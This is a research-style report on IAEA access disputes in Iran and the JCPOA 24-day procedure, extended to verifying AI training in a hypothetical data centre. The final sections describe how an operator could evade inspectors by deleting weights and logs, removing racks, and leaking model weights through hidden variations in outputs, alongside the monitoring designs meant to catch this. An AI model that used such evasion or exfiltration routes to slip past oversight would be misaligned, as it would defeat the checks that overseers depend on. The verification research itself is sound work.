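A later comparison of samples makes sabotage harder to believe. In the 1990s Iran made uranium metal at a Tehran laboratory from an imported compound with distinctive amounts of uranium-234 and uranium-236. When Iran dissolved the leftover metal and waste in 2022, the IAEA took samples and found that some of the Turquzabad particles had the same signature. A saboteur would have needed material from that laboratory or from the same foreign supplier. Iran says nobody had told it about this match, while the IAEA says it had informed Iran, though only recently. The samples from 2019 thus provided more evidence years later, after Iran had stopped admitting inspectors to such places.

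### The refused requests at Varamin and Marivan

Iran also got a warning when the IAEA told it about the results from the Turquzabad particles. According to the IAEA, demolition began in the support area at Marivan immediately afterwards, in July 2019. The IAEA asked Iran to stop on 17 July, but the work went on until December.

In August the IAEA sent Iran a letter about each location, with coordinates and supporting information, asking whether Iran had used or stored nuclear material there. Iran did not reply to either letter or to the reminders, the last of which the IAEA handed over on 17 January 2020.

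The IAEA then gave Iran notice of access to Varamin on 26 January and to Marivan on 27 January. It asked to enter two and three days later, which was more notice than the Protocol requires. It wanted only to take environmental samples.

On 27 January Iran told the IAEA verbally that it was "unable" to provide access to either place. The Protocol uses the same word, and requires a state that is unable to provide access to offer other means of satisfying the IAEA, but Iran did not offer any. In a letter the next day, Iran raised a legal objection rather than a practical obstacle, saying that it would not recognise "any allegation on past activities" and did not consider itself obliged to respond.

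Iran relied on its 2015 nuclear deal with world powers and on a Board resolution from December that year, which ended the Board's consideration of earlier questions about possible weapons work. The IAEA answered that it had made its requests under the safeguards agreement and the Protocol, not to check compliance with the deal. The IAEA's reading seems better, because a state must still declare all its nuclear material after the Board stops discussing a subject, and undeclared uranium might still have been in the country.

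Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, met the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in February, and officials held technical talks in April and May. On 2 June Iran wrote that it was willing to satisfy the IAEA but that "legal ambiguities" remained. It also asked the agency not to call its position on "such non-urgent issue" a denial, according to a second IAEA report. The IAEA replied two days later that there were no ambiguities and that it had already explained its reasons.

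The Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Reach Agreement* noted that the IAEA's questions concerned activities from before 2003 that were not continuing. This partly supported Iran's point about urgency, but evidence of old work can disappear quickly, as it had at Marivan a few months earlier.

The Board passed a resolution in June calling on Iran to cooperate. Grossi then went to Tehran, and on 26 August the two sides announced an agreement. They wrote in their joint statement (IAEA, 2020) that Iran was "voluntarily" providing access to both locations. The word preserved Iran's position that it had no duty to do so. Inspectors reached Marivan on 27 August and Varamin a month later.

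Inspectors took samples at Marivan 213 days after the IAEA gave notice, and at Varamin 246 days after. The treaty's minimum notice is one day. Iran let inspectors in 210 days later than the IAEA had requested at Marivan and 244 days later at Varamin.

Other accounts give slightly different dates. A February 2025 IAEA report puts the Varamin sampling in August 2020, and The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog inspects second site Iran had previously barred access to* puts the first of the two visits in early September. By any of these dates, Iran had delayed access to both places by about seven months or more.

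### Iran's explanations and the 2025 assessment

At Varamin, inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium. Iran again suggested sabotage, then said that the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until this became uneconomic in 2004. Neither the samples nor the satellite images supported this account. Iran objected that failing to find sodium sulphate does not prove that the site never made it. That is fair, but making sodium sulphate would not explain the uranium.

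At Marivan the samples came from the support area and contained depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Iran suggested that the particles came from mining by another country there in the 1960s and 1970s. The IAEA treated this as a possible explanation and told the Board in May 2023 that the matter was no longer outstanding "at this stage". It has since stressed that this does not mean the matter is resolved.

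The IAEA rejected Iran's account of a control bunker at the Marivan test ground. Iran said the bunker had sheltered bomb disposal crews while they destroyed old munitions. The IAEA replied that crews on a large outdoor range do not need a small bunker because they can stand far enough away.

In its May 2025 assessment, the IAEA linked the locations. It judged that Varamin was a pilot plant where, between 1999 and 2003, Iran processed uranium ore into uranium oxide and possibly, on a laboratory scale, into the gas used for enrichment. Iran then packed equipment and material into 13 containers, which ended up at Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018. The IAEA concluded that Iran carried out explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, four of them with full-scale versions of the system that compresses the core of a nuclear weapon. It does not know whether Iran later carried out planned tests there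 that might have used nuclear material.

In the June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said the IAEA had found that the three locations, and possibly others, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. The IAEA could not tell whether that material was still outside safeguards. Iran replied that the same assessment had found no credible signs of such a programme today.

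Iran's main objection is that the case depends on forged documents and photographs from Israel. The IAEA says that it used all the information available to it, including material from third parties. Inspectors could check some of this themselves. They matched old photographs of Marivan and Varamin with the terrain and remaining buildings at the sites, and the particles from Varamin and Turquzabad are strong evidence that uranium had been there. The finding about weapon tests depends much more on the material that Iran disputes, because depleted uranium on a swipe sample cannot show what exploded on a hillside in 2003.

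### Whether notice or refusal gave time for cleaning

At Varamin neither did. The demolition and scraping ended in May 2004, more than 15 years before the IAEA asked about the site.

Iran had also cleared most of Marivan's support area before the IAEA gave notice in January 2020. The Turquzabad results had probably alerted Iran, and the work continued while the IAEA waited for answers to its letter. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, linked the demolition to the IAEA's finding that Iran had planned to make neutron sources there, small devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. They wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, but their explanation fits the dates. Iran blamed scavengers looking for scrap iron and said all the debris was still there when inspectors came.

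A faster request might have saved some of those buildings. The IAEA may skip its questions in urgent cases, and demolition in progress seems to qualify. By 17 July 2019 the IAEA knew enough about the place to ask Iran to stop. If it had given 24 hours' notice that day and Iran had complied, inspectors would have arrived about five months before the demolition ended. Iran might well have refused, as it did in January, but the Board would have learned of the refusal while the demolition was still under way.

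At Turquzabad, signs of cleaning began in July 2018, about two months before the public accusation in September and six months before the IAEA's first question, so the formal notice probably did not prompt the work. The delay after September could still have mattered, because the scraping began during the more than three months the IAEA spent trying to confirm the reports. The IAEA also believes that some containers were moved intact to an unknown location in 2018. Iran insists that workers dismantled all of them on site, and in April 2025 it showed the IAEA a video to demonstrate how quickly this can be done. If Iran is right about the speed, even a short notice period could be long enough to get rid of a container.

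A state may also get some warning before formal notice. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions inspectors planned to ask at future inspections. Iran called the accusation slander. If it is true, Iran could have learned what interested the inspectors before they gave notice.

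The IAEA lists no signs of cleaning at either location while Iran was refusing access, between January 2020 and the visits that August and September. This is limited reassurance, since satellite images would show a bulldozer but not someone wiping a wall or carrying out a box of files.

The clearest loss, at Marivan, came after Iran had let the inspectors in. They visited in August 2020 but could not get into the control bunker, and satellite images from around the end of that year showed that it had been knocked down. The visit had also shown that inspectors were interested in the site.

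All three visits found uranium particles, despite the notice and the refusals. But they did not include Lavisan-Shian, where cleaning probably worked best. The IAEA never asked for complementary access there because it judged that a visit to the razed site would have no value. Inspectors also could not determine from the particles where the containers from Turquzabad had gone or what the bunker had held.

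### After Iran stopped applying the Protocol

On 16 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the Protocol on 23 February (IAEA, 2021). It did so on the same day that Grossi reported the findings on the undeclared locations to the Board. Iran cited a law that its parliament had passed after the United States withdrew from the 2015 deal. Iran regarded the arrangement as voluntary.

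The IAEA has carried out no complementary access in Iran since then. It kept sending questions about Varamin and Turquzabad for years, but it could no longer demand entry to a new location to test the answers. In 2025, Iran offered a visit to the smelter it said had received the containers as scrap. The IAEA was willing to go, but pointed out that a visit would not explain the particles or show what had happened to the containers' contents.

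Routine inspections of declared facilities continued because the safeguards agreement provides for them. They too became harder in September 2023, when Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which the agreement formally allows.

War then interrupted these inspections too. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes what followed.

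In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspections and notifications. The procedures covered all declared facilities and nuclear material, including the facilities that had been attacked, but did not restore complementary access. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

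According to Newsday, by late February 2026 Iran had given inspectors access at least once to each facility unaffected by the attacks, except a power plant under construction at Karun. Iran kept them out of the bombed sites. On 2 February it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

Four days later the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and asked to check the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had been attacked illegally and did not let the inspectors in. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA halted its work a second time.

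Inspectors returned on 1–3 June 2026, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In its report of 4 June, the IAEA wrote that Iran had given it no access to any of the other declared facilities during the reporting period, and no information about their condition. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the first attacks. Nearly a year later, the agency could not say how much of it was left or where it was.

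## The 24-day limit in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the dispute over what can be hidden

Iran kept inspectors out of Marivan and Varamin for about seven months, although in 2015 it had accepted a procedure for settling such disputes within 24 days. The procedure was part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal Iran concluded with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Unlike the Additional Protocol, the JCPOA set a deadline for ending disputes over access. Critics in Washington thought 24 days was long enough for Iran to clean up a secret site, but US government experts disagreed. They argued largely about how long evidence of nuclear work lasts.

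### How the procedure worked

The rules, set out in an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), apply to undeclared locations. The IAEA first tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation, much as it normally would under the Protocol. This step has no time limit. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the IAEA may request access, giving its reasons in writing along with relevant information. The 24 days start with that request.

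Iran and the IAEA first have 14 days to resolve the matter between themselves. Iran can admit the inspectors or propose another way of answering their question. If they do not reach a satisfactory arrangement, the dispute goes to the Joint Commission, in which Iran and the other seven parties to the deal have one vote each. The commission has seven days to advise on the "necessary means" of resolving the IAEA's concerns, by consensus or by at least five votes. Iran then has three days to carry out the advice.

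The United States, the three European countries and the EU had five votes between them, enough to pass a decision over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. The commission normally had a week to meet after a request, which would have used up the whole second stage. For access disputes, it had to meet within three days, according to *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

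Ernest Moniz, the US Energy Secretary and a nuclear physicist, had helped negotiate the deal. In his *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* (2015), he pointed out that the Protocol's 24-hour notice period still applied and that the 24 days only limited how long Iran could draw out a dispute. The annex leaves the Protocol unaffected, which supports his reading. Iran had demanded months of notice during the talks, according to The New York Times' *Provision in Iran Accord Is Challenged by Some Nuclear Experts* (2015).

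Missing the deadline also carried a penalty. Secretary of State John Kerry told the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2015 that if Iran had not provided access after 24 days, it would be in "material breach" and the sanctions could return. The Protocol sets no such fixed consequence for refusing access.

But the 24-day limit did not guarantee a visit, because the commission could have settled for "necessary means" that didn't include one. Bob Corker, the Republican who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, objected that Iran would also learn what the inspectors suspected before the 24 days began. The Protocol has the same weakness, because the IAEA must normally ask the government about its concern before requesting access. A government that knows a dispute may last 24 days also has less reason to grant access after one day.

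### What became of it

The IAEA appears never to have taken an access dispute through all three stages. Its clearest opportunity came in early 2020, when Iran refused access to Varamin and Marivan. If the IAEA had used the deal's procedure when it gave notice, the 24 days would have run out on 19 and 20 February. Instead, it requested access under the Protocol and the safeguards agreement, which kept the requests separate from the dispute over the deal but left them without a deadline.

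The procedure might not have worked by then anyway. President Trump had decided in May 2018 to leave the deal. *Testimony of David Albright* (Albright, 2018) listed "inadequate inspections" among the deal's known weaknesses. Without the United States, the Europeans had only four votes. If the threshold was still five, they would have needed support from Russia or China.

Moniz described the deal as no longer in force in a July 2025 interview with Energy Intelligence (2025). France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of UN sanctions that August, and the sanctions resumed in September, although Iran, Russia and China disputed the step.

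### The case that traces outlast 24 days

American officials defended the limit mainly on technical grounds. Moniz told the Senate that environmental sampling can find microscopic traces of nuclear material even after someone has tried to remove it. He cited a workshop in Tehran, evidently Kalaye Electric, where samples revealed nuclear work despite a six-month delay and a renovation.

An Energy Department official gave The New York Times a more general reason. Testing centrifuges with uranium, converting uranium from one chemical form to another and making uranium metal all contaminate their surroundings. The official compared cleaning up afterwards to getting all the grease off a car that has run for 100,000 miles.

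Uranium can remain detectable for much longer than 24 days. IAEA inspectors first used swipes in the 1990s at a bombed nuclear facility in Iraq, where they wiped damaged items with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The particles in Seoul turned up 15 years after the experiment there. Varamin and Marivan had probably been inactive for nearly two decades when inspectors found uranium at both sites, according to Israel Hayom's *IAEA says it found uranium traces at 2 sites Iran barred it from* (2021).

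Traces may also survive on equipment that has left a site. Iran had bulldozed Lavisan-Shian before the IAEA's visit, but samples from vacuum equipment once stored there contained uranium particles enriched to 36% and 54%, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). Iran blamed the supplier for the contamination. Inspectors can use such traces only if they find the equipment and the state admits where it came from.

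These cases probably make uranium look more persistent than it is. If a state cleaned a building so well that the samples came back negative, outsiders would not know to count it among the cases. The Energy Department had run tests that avoided this problem because the experimenters knew what had been there. According to Politico's *Moniz* (2015), Moniz said that the department's staff had worked with very limited quantities of uranium and tried without success to clean up. He concluded that Iran would need far more than three weeks to be sure it had removed the evidence. This was stronger evidence than the Tehran workshop, but it came from a member of the government that was trying to get the deal through Congress.

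### Small workshops and work without uranium

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, accepted that Iran could not erase a sizeable facility in three weeks without leaving traces. He thought Iran was more likely to cheat on a smaller scale, for instance by making uranium parts for a weapon. He said in a briefing, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Former Nuclear Inspector*, that such work could fit into a building of 239 square yards (200 square metres).

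Heinonen also interpreted the Kalaye case differently from Moniz. He told The New York Times that the renovated parts of the workshop had shown no trace of enrichment, and that inspectors found uranium only where Iran had not renovated. If he is right, the sampling worked because the renovation was incomplete. He expected Iran to have a plan ready the next time.

Another former IAEA inspector, Robert Kelley, dismissed people who thought a uranium metal workshop would be easy to clean as amateurs. Kelley (2016), in *Cutting Through the Fog on 'Possible Military Dimensions' to Iran's Nuclear Programme*, went through the steps to show where the traces would come from:

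- Workers turn uranium hexafluoride gas into a solid called green salt, then heat it with magnesium chips in a strong steel vessel. The uranium metal sinks to the bottom, leaving a contaminated vessel and waste containing uranium.
- They melt and cast the metal in a vacuum furnace. Thin films of uranium on the inside of the furnace burn and flake off as very fine particles, and uranium also gets into crucibles, moulds and pump oil.
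- They machine the castings into shape. This may turn a fifth of the metal or more into small chips, many of which burn in air.
- They dissolve and purify the scrap, because highly enriched uranium is too valuable to throw away. This produces still more waste.

Workers would take samples to laboratories, shower and send their clothes to a laundry, so uranium could end up in the sewers too. They could do much of the work in sealed glove boxes to protect the room, but would then have to get rid of the boxes. They would practise on natural or depleted uranium first, possibly for years, so a workshop could be contaminated before any highly enriched uranium arrived.

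Kelley's example of a suitable building was the one Iraq built at Al Atheer, which covered about 5,000 square metres, 25 times the area in Heinonen's estimate. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the work a cheating state would do in one place. Kelley described a complete production line with recycling and laboratories. A state that needed parts for one bomb and didn't mind wasting uranium could use a smaller workshop, although it would still have to melt and machine the metal. Moniz's remarks to Energy Intelligence in 2025 lend some support to the idea that the work needn't be large. Asked about Iran's capacity to turn uranium into metal after the attacks, he said reproducing it was "not a major effort". Even if such a workshop is easy to build, cleaning it may still be difficult.

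Al Atheer is also weaker evidence for sampling than it first appears. American and British weapons experts identified the building's purpose in 1991 from its design and equipment, before it had received any nuclear material. Of these two clues, a state can at least remove the equipment.

The two sides were closer on work that uses no nuclear material. David Albright, a former weapons inspector in Iraq whose institute took no position on the deal, told The New York Times that three weeks might be ample time to dispose of evidence of high-explosive experiments or of a small plant for making centrifuges. When a congressman raised a similar concern in the House, Moniz conceded that such work would be easier to cover up. Iran could also offer an innocent explanation for explosives tests, because armed forces test conventional explosives in chambers. Inspectors would have to show, for example,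 that the explosives had surrounded a hemispherical shape and detonated at several points at once.

Parchin, the Iranian military site where such tests may have taken place, is an example. The Washington think tank FDD (2016) described how Iran demolished five buildings near the suspected one and paved over much of the area. In 2015 Iran took samples there itself while the IAEA watched remotely. The samples contained two chemically modified particles of natural uranium, but no explosive compounds that would have supported Iran's claim to have stored chemicals for explosives there. Two particles are enough to raise questions about the site, but inspectors can learn little from them about what exploded in the building.

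The deal also banned computer models of nuclear explosions. Inspectors could in principle have used the 24-day procedure to look for them, because it covered any activity inconsistent with the deal. But someone can copy the files to a portable drive and wipe the computer in an afternoon, so even the Protocol's 24-hour notice period would usually be too long.

The table summarises how long each side thought Iran would need to remove the evidence. Most said only whether 24 days would be enough.

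| Activity | Officials and other defenders of the limit | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear facility | More than 24 days | More than 24 days (Heinonen) |
| Testing centrifuges with uranium | More than 24 days; traces survived six months in Tehran (Moniz) | Weeks for the parts of a building that Iran renovates (Heinonen) |
| Making uranium metal parts | More than 24 days (Kelley) | Possibly less than 24 days in a small workshop (Heinonen) |
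| Small plant making centrifuges, without uranium | No estimate | Possibly less than 24 days (Albright) |
| Explosives tests without uranium | Easier to cover up, but no time given (Moniz) | Possibly less than 24 days (Albright) |
| Explosives tests with uranium | Hard to hide, but no time given (Energy Department official) | No separate estimate |
| Computer models | No estimate | No estimate |

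Robert Einhorn, who was on the American negotiating team until 2013, took a middle position. He believed inspections without notice had never been achievable, but he would have preferred a limit shorter than 24 days. He thought Iran could probably remove evidence of "lesser activities", but that this would be harder the more significant the activity. That is reassuring about enrichment plants but less so about explosives tests, which are significant because a state with enough uranium still needs a working design.

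A shorter limit would have helped most against renovation meant to hide evidence. In 24 days a crew can replace a floor, retile a wall and repaint, which it could hardly do in 24 hours. Portable things such as centrifuges, cameras and papers can be moved out on the first night, so for those it matters little whether inspectors arrive after two days or 24.

### A simple deterrence calculation

Inspections can succeed without catching anyone if the risk of being caught is high enough to stop a government from cheating. How high depends on what the government stands to gain or lose. Let G be the gain from a secret project that succeeds and L the loss if inspectors catch it, both compared with staying honest. If the chance of detection is p, the average payoff from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. When p is greater than G/(G + L), this payoff is negative, and a government that cares only about the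 average will not cheat.

If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, so a chance of detection above 10% deters the government.

Inspectors can detect the project only if they choose the right place and the evidence survives until they arrive. The chance of detection is therefore the chance of selection multiplied by the chance of survival. The table uses invented numbers, with G set to 1 and L to 9.

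| Chance of selection | Chance that evidence survives | Chance of detection | Average payoff from cheating | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | −0.8 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | +0.4 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.2 | Yes |

The first row could represent work with uranium, if Moniz was right about traces, and the second a set of explosives experiments that Iran could clear away in three weeks. The 24-day limit would then deter the uranium work but not the explosives experiments. When the chance of selection is 0.2, the chance that evidence survives has to stay above one half for deterrence to work.

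In the third row, inspectors make up for lost evidence by choosing the right place more often. On a declared site, the IAEA could do this by visiting more buildings, but at undeclared locations it would need more tips or clues from satellite images. In the earlier example of a 40-building research centre, the yearly chance of a visit to any one building was about 5%. At that rate, the loss would have to be about 19 times the gain to deter a one-year project, even if all the evidence survived.

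### What the calculation leaves out

Inspectors can find evidence of cheating without being able to prove a violation. The Washington Examiner published the argument that no country would give up the deal unless the IAEA was certain of significant cheating and could explain what it was. If the evidence convinces other governments only half the time, the 0.18 in the first row falls to 0.09, just below the threshold, and a state would expect to gain from cheating.

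The calculation also treats the chance that inspectors select a site as independent of the chance that evidence survives there. A government would hide its work in the building that inspectors seem least likely to visit and prepare it for quick cleaning. It may also learn of the inspectors' interest from their first question, so the places they are most likely to visit may be those where the least evidence survives.

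A government can also refuse access. If refusal brings the same penalty as being caught, as Kerry promised for the 24-day limit, the government gains nothing by keeping inspectors out. But if refusal brings only a critical resolution months later, a government with something to hide will usually prefer to refuse. A firm deadline that other governments enforce may therefore deter cheating more than the chance that evidence survives would alone suggest.

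Inspectors are more likely to detect a longer project. At a 6% chance of detection each year, the chance over two years is about 12%, which is back above the threshold. But this holds only if inspectors have a new chance to visit each year and the penalty is as large in the second year as in the first.

The gain and the loss are the least certain numbers. A government that expects an invasion may value a bomb so highly that no sanctions would outweigh it. If the loss only equals the gain, the threshold rises to 0.5, and no row in the table comes close to that.

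Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied a more realistic version in which the inspector also chooses a strategy. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an inspector who has fewer visits than the other side has opportunities to cheat. Michael Maschler later showed that the inspector can do better by committing to and announcing the odds of a visit while keeping the actual choice secret. In the example above, the inspector would announce a chance of selection slightly above 0.11 if survival is 0.9, and slightly above 0.33 if it is 0.3. Cutting survival by two-thirds therefore triples the number of visits needed for the same deterrence.

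There is little direct evidence of how governments respond to such odds. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand challenge inspections of suspected sites, but none had done so when Arms Control Wonk's *Monitoring Provisions of the Iran Agreement* compared the treaty with the Iran deal. The post argued that the treaty's norms had still helped to keep the number of violators small. The unused right to demand inspections may have contributed, but so may the weapons' limited military value. There is much more research on ordinary crime, and reviews by the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If governments behave similarly, a better chance of finding evidence would deter them more than the formula implies, and the threat of harsher sanctions would deter them less.

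## An AI data centre: what could change before inspectors arrive

The dispute over the 24-day limit was about how long evidence of nuclear work lasts. Evidence in an AI data centre varies even more in how long it lasts. An operator could erase some of it within seconds of receiving notice, while other evidence would still be there a year later.

A hypothetical data centre has 100,000 AI chips, and its government has declared the site to an inspectorate. The operator says it only runs finished AI models for customers. The inspectors suspect it has also trained a large new model without the approval that an agreement requires. They give notice and arrive two hours, 24 hours or several days later.

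### What the inspectors would be looking for

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The operator mounts them in tall cabinets called racks and links them so that thousands can work on one job.

A training run is a job that creates or improves a model. Chips feed data through the model, compare its output with the intended output, and slightly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs in which hundreds or thousands of chips work for weeks or months and make thousands or millions of adjustments. Inference is the use of a finished model, and it doesn't change the weights. Logs are records that computers write automatically, for example of which job ran on which chips and who started it.

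Inspectors would learn little about any of this by walking through the building, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or running one for a customer. Unlike uranium work, which contaminates a room, a computation leaves a lasting trace only if something records it.

The run may also have ended long before the notice. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, mention a US rule, rescinded in January 2025, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If we assume each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the whole data centre would reach that threshold in 29 days. With only 8,000 of its chips, it would need about a year. Even inspectors who arrived without notice could be months too late to see the run.

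### Two hours, a day and a week

If the job is still running, the operator can stop it at once. Whatever was in the chips' working memory normally disappears when the power goes off.

The operator can move a finished model almost as quickly. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a link of 100 gigabits a second as typical for the edge of a data centre. Such a link could carry the model in 160 seconds, or 45 copies of it in two hours. The operator can delete the model or the logs without using a link. Even two hours' notice therefore gives the operator far more time than it needs to move or delete files that only it holds.

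Chips take longer to move. At an assumed 72 chips per rack, the data centre has about 1,390 racks. A crew removing ten racks an hour around the clock would need nearly six days to clear the building. It could remove 20 racks (1.4% of the chips) in two hours and 240 racks (17%) in 24 hours. The pace is a guess, and two crews would halve the time.

The building would still be there after any plausible notice period. At an assumed 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the data centre draws about 110 megawatts, so it needs large electrical and cooling equipment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect that satellites could spot cooling units, heat and the movement of computing equipment. Inspectors could therefore establish that a large data centre existed, even if the operator had removed the chips.

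| Evidence | After 2 hours | After 24 hours | After 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running job | Possibly gone | Possibly gone | Possibly gone |
| Weights and logs that only the operator holds | Possibly gone | Possibly gone | Possibly gone |
| Chips | At least 98% still there | At least 82% still there | Possibly gone |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | Still there | Still there | Mostly still there |
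| Records at the electricity supplier and network company | Still there | Still there | Still there, if the company keeps them that long |
| Records that the inspectorate already has | Still there | Still there | Still there |

The records in the last two rows are the closest equivalent to uranium particles, which inspectors found at Varamin 16 years after Iran had cleared the site. Unlike the particles, though, a company's records may be deleted on schedule. If the electricity supplier keeps meter readings for a year and the network company keeps traffic totals for three months, an inspectorate that began asking questions after six months could still learn how much power the data centre had used, but not how much data had left it.

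Power records would also show how the operator reacted to the notice. If consumption fell sharply ten minutes after it arrived, the inspectors could ask why. Wasil and colleagues think total energy use can give a rough estimate of the computation performed, though perhaps one accurate enough to detect only large violations. Traffic totals would be less useful for detecting a stolen or hidden model, because 2 terabytes is under 0.2% of what a 100-gigabit link can carry in a day.

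Inspectors would also have to allow for genuine hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's published experience of training Llama 3. At that rate, this data centre would have about 48 failures a day, or four during a two-hour notice period. A few chips with missing logs would therefore not prove tampering, but ordinary failures would be unlikely to explain 8,000 chips losing their logs on the same afternoon.

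### Snapshots that wait for the inspectors

Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should keep evidence for a later visit. A chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. It would give the inspectors a hash of each transcript, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors could then check the transcript later without learning trade secrets now.

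Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator to match each snapshot to a transcript. The two sides would check that retraining from the transcript would very probably produce that snapshot. An operator that deleted a transcript after receiving notice would gain nothing, because it could no longer explain the snapshot.

If a secret run used 8,000 of the 100,000 chips, a random sample of only 36 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one that was used in the run. Inspectors had a much lower chance of choosing the right building in the earlier example of a nuclear research centre. The chance is higher here because a large training run cannot fit in a small part of a data centre.

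But 8,000 chips fill only 111 racks, which the crew could remove in about 11 hours. Most of those racks would still be there when the inspectors arrived if they gave two hours' notice, but with 24 hours' notice all of them could be gone, and inspectors who sampled the remaining chips would find nothing. The inspectorate therefore needs a list, compiled before it gives notice, of every chip in the building, so that a missing chip counts as a discrepancy.

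Cameras and jointly monitored gates would help keep that list accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of perimeter monitoring as feasible within two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimated the expense and disruption of inspecting AI chips. He expected the burden to be similar to that of nuclear inspections, or lower.

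The snapshots are further from being ready to use. Shavit presented a design with unsolved problems, and noted that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed checking chip logs against training transcripts as "requires R&D". Wasil and colleagues doubt that inspections of data centres could detect unauthorised training without such logs.

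### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An ordinary log is weak evidence because the operator can edit it before the inspectors arrive. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash depends on the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes such a ledger, designed to value training data. It records a chain of hashes that starts with the list of training documents and the model's starting weights and continues to the finished model. An auditor can replay the chain and compare the result with the final hash.

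An inspectorate would mainly need to get the log's latest hash regularly, and how often the operator sent it would matter more than how much notice the operator got. An operator that had to send the hash every hour could rewrite at most the last hour of the log without being caught, whether the notice period was two hours or two weeks.

The ledger's checks show that nobody has changed the log, but not that the chips carried out the training it describes. An operator could also log one job accurately and not log another at all.

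Several designs are meant to close this gap by having the hardware produce the record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that measure their own activity and sign the readings cryptographically, so that a verifier can confirm which device each reading came from. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests attaching a "receipt" to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. Inspectors could add up the receipts back to the random starting weights and check directly whether a model had exceeded a limit such as 10²⁶ operations.

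Re-running the training would be a more direct test, but repeating a month of work on 100,000 chips is not feasible. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes checking a random sample of steps instead, using fast fingerprints of the model's state to limit the computation needed. It also aims to show that a developer did not use particular data. Some earlier methods offered full mathematical proof of the training, but only for tiny models.

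### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues would put the recording equipment at the data centre's boundary. Their device would sit on every data cable leaving the site, compute hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectorate. The operator would store the traffic itself. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where it would be checked without the inspectors seeing its contents.

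If the operator deleted the data during the notice period, the inspectorate would still have the hash and could ask what was missing. It could also check records at random. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

Each side could watch the device through passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, but the complete system still needs testing.

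They also found a serious weakness. Small variations in a model's ordinary answers could carry hidden information past the device. They estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak up to about 40 megabits a second this way. At half that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take more than nine days to leave the hypothetical data centre, instead of under three minutes. Making the model's answers exactly reproducible would reduce the leak further.

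The device would make it harder to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it would not stop the run itself. It would be useless if the operator had another way to send data.

### What the power supply reveals

Training has a recognisable pattern of electricity use because all the chips work in step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which peak power use left about 3% of capacity spare during training and about 21% during inference.

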